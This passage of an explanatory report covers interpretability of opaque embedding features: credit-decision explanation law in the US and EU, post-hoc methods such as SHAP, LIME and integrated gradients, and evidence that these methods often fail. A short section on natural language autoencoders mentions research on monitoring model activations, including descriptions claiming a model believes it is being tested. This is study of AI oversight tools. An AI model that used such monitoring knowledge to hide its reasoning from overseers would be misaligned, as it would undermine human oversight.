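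The group names seem to add little accuracy. When the researchers instead chose the same number of anchors only for being far apart in the embedding, boosted trees scored 0.891 on the emergency task, almost the same as with clinical groups. The predictive information evidently comes mostly from the embedding, which remains a black box. A clinician can read "lung disease: 1" but can't see why the embedding placed a particular diagnosis near the lung anchor.

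Unlike the weights on income and debt, xMICD features have familiar names but not quite the familiar meanings, which can lead to serious misunderstandings. For example, code Z66 stands for a do-not-resuscitate order. It became one of the influential features for predicting death in intensive care when anchors were chosen for distance, though it had not been one when the model used raw codes. Vatiwutipong and colleagues see this as a useful discovery about patients in critical condition, but they stress that a high value doesn't mean the patient has such an order. They rate xMICD features as only partly trackable and partly simulatable on Zytek's properties, and they did not test whether clinicians interpret the values correctly.

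### What the law requires

A lender that can't translate its features may be unable to give the explanations that the law requires. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not specific enough.

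In the example model, an applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average and whose debt is one above scores −1.1 − 0.2 = −1.3. If the lender approves scores above zero, it refuses this applicant mainly because of low income. A lender that had bought the components from a supplier without the loadings could say only that PC1 was too low, which the applicant could hardly check or act on.

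A major revision of Regulation B in 2026 kept the duty to give reasons. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, took effect on 21 July and concerns disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the rule eliminates the "effects test", which allowed challenges to neutral-looking criteria that fall more heavily on one group. Opaque features can have this effect because a component can unintentionally act as a proxy for race. Applicants now have one fewer way to challenge the effect under this regulation, so an accurate statement of reasons is more valuable to them.

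European law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

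The Court of Justice interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as entitling her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula and the value it gave her on each factor. The Court held that the company must explain its system even if it is complex, but that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

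A list of weights on V1 to V28 would clearly fail this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender in the example could say that the applicant would have needed about €12,000 more income, with the same debt. It can find this figure by changing the income, rerunning the whole system and checking whether the decision changes. This works even if the system includes a non-linear encoder, because nothing has to be inverted. But the lender needs access to the encoder and the original data, so a lender that receives only hashed columns can't do it.

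A company also cannot simply refuse to explain its features on the grounds that the loadings are a trade secret. It must give the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's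 *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

It is unclear whether borrowers can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended it that summer, did not postpone this article. The Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which apply to the uses in Annex III only from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before then, while a borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Even after that date, the amended Act will generally not cover high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly, although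 those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. At the end of 2026, a borrower contesting an automated credit refusal in the EU therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

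## What does a post-hoc explanation report when the inputs are opaque?

A lender that can't translate its features back into familiar terms can still apply a post-hoc explanation method to its model. Most of these methods work on any list of numbers, so the software can chart how much each of 768 embedding coordinates contributed to a refusal. To give the applicant something readable, developers have to explain the decision in terms of words, past cases or descriptions instead. Each alternative relies on an extra assumption.

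### Shapley values depend on the axes

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins a group of colleagues:

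φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where d is the number of employees, v(S) is the profit when group S works, and the sum runs over every group without employee i. The factorials give the same result as letting the employees arrive one at a time, noting how much each adds, and averaging over all possible orders of arrival.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted this to machine learning in a method called SHAP. The features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. For a linear model whose features are independent of each other, the formula reduces to

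φᵢ = wᵢ × (zᵢ − mean of zᵢ).

The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

In the earlier example, the letter's embedding is (3, 1), the weights are (2, −1) and the score is 5. If the average letter has the embedding (1, 1), its score is 1. The first coordinate's share is then 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and the second's is −1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the second coordinate seems irrelevant. After the 45-degree rotation, the same formula gives shares of 3 and 1.

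Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of shares satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the prediction. But the proof assumes a given list of features. Rotating the axes produces a new list with its own unique set of shares, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one list over the other.

The total is 4 whichever axes are used. If the lender's model also uses income and debt, the lender can treat the whole embedding as a single feature and report that the letter added four points compared with an average letter. This figure might show that the letter mattered more than the applicant's income, but it doesn't show what in the letter made the difference.

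### What replaces a missing input?

A model trained on 768 input features can't run on 767, so a method that measures the effect of leaving one out has to replace its value with another, called a baseline. The choice of baseline can change the explanation completely.

Zero is a common baseline, but its meaning is often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues compare two linear models that make identical predictions and differ only in how they code gender. A man's gender gets a share of 0 when male is coded as 0, and −10 when male is coded as 1. Using the average as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but the average of a gender column describes someone who is half male and half female.

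Many methods therefore replace the missing value with values from many other cases and average the results. They can draw these values from all cases, which produces unrealistic combinations, or only from cases that resemble this one in the remaining features. The second approach can give credit to features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not include body mass index, yet the index ranked as highly important in Shapley values computed this way because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

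With embeddings, the first approach combines some coordinates from one letter with the rest from another, and possibly no text has the resulting embedding. This does no harm if the classifier is linear, since each coordinate then has the same effect everywhere. If the classifier is a neural network, the explanation depends on how the network responds to inputs unlike any it saw in training. The second approach needs letters that match on several hundred coordinates, and there won't be any. Chen and colleagues recommend training another deep model to estimate what the predictions would be, but then the explanation of one black box depends on a second. (Developers can also train the original model to cope with missing inputs, but this is no longer a post-hoc method.)

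### Adding up columns with a common origin

When several opaque columns come from one familiar feature, developers can add up their contributions. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú et al., 2021) does this for a boosted-tree model that estimates household income from heavily processed survey data on education, possessions and housing. Governments use such estimates to decide who gets social support, because many people in poorer countries work informally and have no reliable income records.

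The method measures the effect of a feature such as schooling by replacing the household's value with each value found in the survey, predicting the income again each time, and averaging the differences, with more weight on common values. If preprocessing has split one answer into several yes/no columns, one can add the effects of those columns. A better option is to change the original answer and rerun the preprocessing, which keeps the columns consistent, so that no household is marked as living in two regions.

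Even after the preprocessing is rerun, the software can accept combinations of features that are impossible in real life. The first version of the method created ten-year-olds with graduate degrees. Carrillo and colleagues then divided the population into eight subsets by age and formal employment. After changing one feature, they redrew closely related features from the matching subset. This removed most of the impossible households, but the figure for schooling now includes the effects of the features that changed with it.

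The approach assumes that each column has a single origin. All 768 coordinates of the embedding come from the letter, so adding up their attributions gives the total of four points again. The attributions can't be grouped by word, because each coordinate depends on every word in the letter.

### Deleting words

LIME, the method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) present in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describes each case using an "interpretable representation" instead of the model's input coordinates. For a text, this is a list of which words are present, and for an image, which patches are visible. The method works even if the classifier itself reads embeddings.

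To explain a decision about a letter, LIME creates thousands of copies with random words deleted. It runs each copy through the embedding network and the classifier and records the score. Then it fits a linear model g to these scores f by minimising

Σ (closeness of the copy to the original) × (f − g)²

while allowing g to use only a few words. The weights of g are the explanation. They describe the network and the classifier as one system, so they can't show which of the two is responsible for an odd result.

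Suppose an applicant writes "I never missed a payment", which scores 2. The sentence scores −3 without "never", and 0 without "missed" or without both words. If the four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives "never" a weight of 2.5 and "missed" a weight of −0.5, which are also their Shapley values. The applicant would conclude that "missed" counted against them, although it raised their sentence's score by two points. The weight is negative because it averages the effect of "missed" with and without "never", and without "never" the sentence means the opposite of what the applicant meant.

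The calculation also used the score of "I never a payment", which no applicant would write. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with a similar explainer, shows some of the texts generated with its default settings, including one that begins "As my kidney , isn' any". LIME assumes that the system's scores for such fragments are a good guide to its scores for ordinary prose, but an embedding network trained on complete sentences may place fragments almost anywhere in the embedding space.

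Some patterns can't be expressed in the chosen vocabulary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no list of visible patches could explain. A lender's system might mark down letters for clumsy grammar, and LIME would still assign the effect to individual words. The developer can check how closely the linear model matches the system's scores on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the result to the user. This would warn the user of a poor match, though a good match would only show that the word weights predict how the score changes when words are removed.

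### Tracing the score back through the encoder

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which uses the network's gradients instead of deleting words. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. By itself it can be misleading. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole rise.

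The method therefore starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the share is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In general, the shares add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral.

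A text network begins by looking up a list of numbers for each word. These numbers are as opaque as those in the finished embedding, but each one belongs to a known word, so a developer can add up the shares for each word. The sum is the dot product of the word's displacement from the baseline and its average gradient, so it doesn't depend on the axes, unlike the share of a single coordinate. This requires access to the network's internals, which a lender that buys finished embeddings from a supplier may not have.

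In one of the paper's experiments, a network classified questions by the type of answer they called for. The method highlighted "how many" in questions with numerical answers, as one would hope, but it also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. A developer can act on this without knowing anything about the coordinates.

The method still needs a baseline. For images, this is usually a black picture, but the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so black pixels always get a share of zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) avoids this by using many real images as baselines and averaging the results. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues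 use a baseline in which every word is a list of zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

Two principled methods can disagree even with the same baseline. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual values are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

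Knowing which parts of an input affected a network's output also doesn't show how the network used them. When the researchers applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, it gave positive shares to the edges of lesions and negative shares to their interiors. A doctor can see that the edges mattered, but not whether the network was responding to their sharpness, their colour or the size of the lesion. The paper states that it does not address the network's logic or the interactions between inputs. In the applicant's sentence, highlighting both "never" and "missed" would not show whether the network had used them in combination.

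### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision, like the extra €12,000 of income in the earlier credit example. For the linear classifier, the smallest such change moves the letter about 2.24 units, from (3, 1) to (1, 2).

However, there may be no letter with the embedding (1, 2). The calculation allows any point in the space, but real texts may occupy only a small part of it. The lender can instead search among actual texts by editing and rescoring the letter, as described earlier. Every result is then a real input with a real score, a considerable advantage over the other methods.

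The search needs a measure of how small an edit is. Adding one word is a small edit by most measures, but "I missed a payment" and "I never missed a payment" describe different borrowers. An applicant who missed a payment can't act on advice to say otherwise. In images, the smallest change may also be meaningless to people, because tiny, carefully designed changes can alter a network's output while leaving the content the same. Carrillo and colleagues list similar difficulties for ordinary tables, where it is hard to define the distance between households described by both numbers and categories, and where finding the closest realistic alternative can take too long.

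### Showing similar past cases

Another option is to retrieve the past letters whose embeddings are closest to the new letter's. The applicant then gets complete, readable documents instead of coordinates. This assumes that closeness in the embedding reflects what the classifier responds to, which may not be true.

Suppose there are past letters at (4, 3) and (1, 2). Both are about 2.24 from the new letter, so a search by distance treats them as equally similar. But the classifier gives the first a score of 5, the same as the new letter, and the second a score of 0. The search misses this difference because it doesn't use the classifier. The exact breakdown of a linear model's score into contributions from past letters, described earlier, doesn't have this flaw. With hundreds of coordinates, even the nearest letter may be too far away to count as similar, a problem Carrillo and colleagues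 also mention.

Closeness is also ambiguous. Opitz and colleagues point out that a similarity score can reflect shared meaning, a related topic, relevance to a query or the same words. One experiment in their survey asked retrieval systems to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than random ordering. An applicant who has never missed a payment could therefore be shown the letter of someone who has missed one.

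Developers can extend integrated gradients to explain the similarity score itself. Because the score depends on two texts, the method assigns shares of it to pairs of words, one from each text. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, these shares add up to the similarity score of 0.618 with an error of 0.001. The exact version requires further training of the embedding model, while an approximate version works on existing models. Neither version shows whether the similarity is a good reason to refuse a loan.

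### Describing an embedding in words

Developers can also train a language model to describe the embedding as a whole. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system for films, called ELM. A small added network converts a film's embedding into a form that the language model can process like a word. The researchers trained the system on 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot or writing a review, without giving it the film's title. Another language model, which was given the title, wrote the target answers.

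They checked the results by embedding each description and comparing it with the original embedding, and by asking 100 people to rate the output. For plot summaries, the cosine similarity was 0.91 and the raters scored consistency with the plot at 0.87 out of 1. For descriptions of what two films had in common, the cosine similarity was 0.86, but the raters' score dropped to 0.37. Evidently, a description can be wrong about the films even when its embedding is close to the original.

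ELM can also describe points that match no existing film, such as one halfway between *Forrest Gump* and another film. These points have no plot to check the descriptions against, and the descriptions became less consistent with the embedding as the points moved away from real films.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its output. One network turns an activation into a short English text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training starts with explanations written by another language model and then rewards accurate reconstruction. The reconstruction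 tests whether the text preserves the activation's content. The paper's other example, Activation Oracles, are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation, and they have no such test.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found good evidence that descriptions of a model's activations contain real information. They asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

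The descriptions also contained many false claims. A short final stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, although doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. This method only works for claims that someone can check against the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the claim, found in some descriptions, that a model believes it is being tested. An activation that encoded only the artificial style of the prompt would pass the same checks, so accurate reconstruction can't confirm the claim about belief.

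Text embeddings are a further difficulty because many average over all the words in a text. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches, the descriptions became steadily worse at revealing a secret word that showed up mainly at one position. Averaging preserved information spread over a whole passage much better. A description of the applicant's letter might therefore correctly mention loan repayments but leave out the word "never".

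Even a complete description of the embedding would not explain the refusal, which also depends on the classifier. In a related test on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing checked whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance did not improve after early training or with richer inputs, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The lender still has to change the letter and run the system again to find out whether a different letter would have been approved.

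## How have post-hoc explanations fared when tested?

Rudin bases her case against post-hoc explanations partly on a logical argument. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation of a model that really is too complicated to read must therefore differ from the model, and so be wrong about it, in some cases.

### Must an explanation sometimes be wrong?

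Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and because nobody knows which cases those are, nobody can trust the explanation or the model. Some recent methods come close to that figure. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) trained an interpretable model to imitate how large language models classify texts. It compares each sentence with a set of example sentences and adds up the results. It agreed with the language models 89.6% of the time on average, but agreement ranged from 70% for one model sorting encyclopedia entries to almost 99% for another judging hotel reviews.

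Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly can be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret model whose scores the news organisation ProPublica analysed by fitting a linear model to them. ProPublica found that race helped to predict the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear model could have used race to compensate for nonlinearity that it couldn't represent. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations. The same objection applies to the stand-in that Wei and colleagues built, because it processes the text with its own encoder. They try to reduce the problem by giving it information about which words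 most affected the language model, but this information comes from another post-hoc method.

Rudin's logical argument holds against explanations meant to replace the whole model. Sokol and Vogt point out that an explanation can be partial and still true. In a decision tree, an algorithm can compare two neighbouring leaves and report which condition separates a refusal from an approval. A chart can show how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A separate algorithm produces both explanations after training, and both are exactly right about the cases they cover.

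Sokol and Vogt consider an explanation guaranteed to be truthful only if it comes directly from a transparent model and uses that model's features. This guarantee helps little when people can't understand the features. For a linear classifier on embeddings, the guaranteed explanation is a list of coordinates, and it loses the guarantee when a developer translates it into words.

*Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, defends approximate explanations. Scientists learn from models they know are simplified, and experts often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately. Oh argues that a post-hoc explanation can likewise provide knowledge if its users state where it is only approximate and test its predictions. For example, if a diagnostic model seems to rely on a certain protein, biologists can investigate whether that protein plays a part in the disease.

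Oh and Rudin disagree less than it seems. Oh defends using explanations in science, where other people can check a hypothesis before anyone acts on it, while Rudin is mainly concerned with courts, hospitals and lenders. Oh also explicitly excludes from this defense methods that perform no better than random attribution, and only experiments can identify those methods.

### Explanations of random networks

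In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a method's highlighting stays the same after either change, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

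Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People presumably found the maps convincing because a bird's outline seems like a good reason to classify an image as a bird.

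After randomisation, the signs of the shares that integrated gradients assigned became unrelated to the original ones, but the bird remained visible in the picture because the method multiplies each gradient by the input. Someone looking at the picture could have mistaken it for a legitimate explanation.

A method can also fail a test because of the images chosen. If a photograph contains only one object, a sensible network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects and trained different networks to identify different ones. Guided backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different for a random network. The original tests are therefore good evidence that a convincing saliency map proves little, but weaker evidence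 that a particular method is useless.

The problem also occurs with text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. A simple classifier trained on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, presumably because even random weights preserve some information about the words.

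The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and counting only the difference between the two results as a finding. For classifiers trained on activations, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. A lender could do the same with its embedding network. If a random encoder also yields a direction that separates letters about missed payments from the rest, finding such a direction in the real encoder is poor evidence that it learned anything about debt.

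### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal for which two methods gave opposite results on whether bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

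The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on tables, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. Most pairs of methods gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the 11 words they each ranked highest in a news article. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked whole patches similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the rankings of single pixels by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

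Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they measure different things. But people who use them need to know which result to act on. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

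A dishonest developer can also build a biased model whose explanations look innocent, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't accept an innocent-looking explanation as evidence that the model is harmless.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that meet two conditions. The shares a method assigns to the features must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. If the model only adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share must also depend only on its own effect.

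Suppose two lenders use models whose only input is income, and both models give a score of 0 at the baseline income of 0. The first lender's score rises steadily to 2 at an income of 1 and keeps rising. The second lender's score rises to 3 at an income of 0.5, then falls to 2 at an income of 1 and keeps falling. An applicant with an income of 1 scores 2 with both lenders, so income gets a share of 2 in both explanations. A small pay rise would help this applicant with the first lender and hurt with the second, but even an expert couldn't tell from the explanation whether it would help or hurt.

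The theorem generalises this example. Suppose someone uses the attribution to guess whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model and sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each in the worst case. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

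Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than chance. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to the feature at all.

A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

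The theorem has important exceptions. Attributions for linear models are reliable, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. But people usually want to know about larger changes, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) blames this mismatch for the failures of gradient methods. The theorem also assumes features that can take many values, so it doesn't directly cover explanations based on deleting words. Those explanations can also give a word the wrong sign, as with the negative weight on "missed" in the applicant's sentence.

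Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. To learn whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, for example, a developer can change the watermark in many images and see whether the outputs change. This is slower than computing one attribution, but it measures the watermark's effect on the outputs.

### Explanations that change with retraining

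Even a correct attribution may become wrong when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio. Because these features are strongly correlated, training can produce two models that predict equally well, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking would put a different feature first for each model, so a single ranking for both must be unfaithful to one of them, unless it declares a tie.

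This is almost the entire proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in the proof language Lean. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which brings reversals below 1%, and reporting features as tied when the data can't separate them.

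They warn that a lender's stated reason for refusing someone could depend on the random seed used in training. This would be troubling, but the reason could still be accurate. If the lender used the model that relies on income, low income really was the reason. The average over 25 models describes what the data support, which may differ from what the lender's one model did. The lender could avoid this discrepancy by making its decisions with all 25 models. The survey also averaged each feature's importance over many cases, so the 68% doesn't measure how often the reason given to one applicant would change.

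### A test inside a language model

Few of these experiments involve features that a network has learned. In one that does, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to re-express the model's activations as a few active features from a dictionary of 32,768. They then trained classifiers on these features to recognise positive reviews, and explained the classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method.

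They then altered 116 of the features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). They agreed much less with the size of the measured effects (0.28 at best), and they did not reliably predict whether a feature made "wonderful" more or less likely. Agreement between the methods was therefore poor evidence that they had correctly described what the features did.

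SHAP may still have described the classifiers accurately. Its values for the linear classifier were exact, yet they too correlated only weakly with the size of the effects in GPT-2 (0.26) and not at all with their direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately compared explanations of the classifier with the behaviour of the underlying language model, and the classifier and language model evidently use the features differently. A lender that explains its classifier perfectly may likewise learn little about the embedding network that supplies the classifier's inputs.

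They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that the source of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random ones fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the only emotional word, SHAP did no better than chance (0.52). If this holds for other models, attributions will be especially poor at explaining refusals caused by something an applicant left out. But the experiment covered only one small model, one layer and one task.

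### Measures of faithfulness disagree too

Researchers often test explanations by deleting the words that a method ranks highest. Two common scores are

comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the highlighted words

sufficiency = output for the full text − output with only the highlighted words.

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, because those words were enough. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

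Suppose a lender's system gives a refusal probability of 0.9 to any letter that contains "missed payment" or "unpaid debt", and 0.1 to every other letter. An applicant's letter contains both phrases, and two explanation methods each highlight two words in it.

| Highlighted words | Refusal probability without them | Refusal probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
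| "missed", "payment" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "missed", "unpaid" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Missed payment" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it is enough for a refusal by itself. "Missed" and "unpaid" are the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because deleting them breaks up both phrases. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. The applicant might want to know what it would take to be approved, while an auditor might want to know whether a missed payment is enough for a refusal.

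Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open some choices, which people have to settle by considering what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. One bank had proposed choosing the reasons with the largest average Shapley contributions, up to a fixed number. Shanklin and colleagues found that the rules and purpose of the notices justify some parts of this procedure but leave others unresolved.

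Other measures have similar weaknesses. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when researchers test image explanations by removing or restoring pixels, the ranking of the methods depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels. Some evaluations check whether the shares add up to the change in the output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make them add up pass trivially.

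This makes it hard to rank current methods. Wei and colleagues compared their stand-in with four older methods on seven measures, and it had the best average score on each. Its average comprehensiveness was 0.19, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients, the best of the older methods on this measure. But results varied widely between tasks. When Llama 3.2 3B judged film reviews, deleting the sentences that the older methods ranked highest made the model slightly more confident on average. Either the methods had picked the wrong sentences, or the reviews contained so many sentences expressing the same opinion that no single one mattered.

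### Is there only one correct explanation?

Several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well, so better measurements might not settle every disagreement. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

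One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute this is to check that A or B is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for A without B, then for B without A, and accept either. These procedures always give the same answer but go through different intermediate steps.

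Méloux and colleagues searched for such procedures inside the network using the criteria researchers apply to much larger models. They found many parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same part. In another test, they changed the network's internal values and checked whether the output changed as a proposed procedure predicted. More than one procedure got a perfect score. Complete access to a network therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, at least under these criteria.

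*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the observations are too few or too limited to rule out the alternatives. A network can also contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the output, like the two phrases in the refused letter, so more targeted experiments may be needed. An explanation that mentions only one of these mechanisms is incomplete, even if every test of that mechanism succeeds.

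Whether conflicting explanations matter depends on what people want from them. Méloux and colleagues note that an engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. The conflict is more worrying for someone who wants to know why the system made a decision, since two incompatible explanations can't both describe how it did so.

### Do explanations help people?

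Accurate explanations and readable models can both fail to help their readers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models made identical predictions but had different numbers of features, and only some participants could see the models' internal workings.

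People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow the model when following it would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information.

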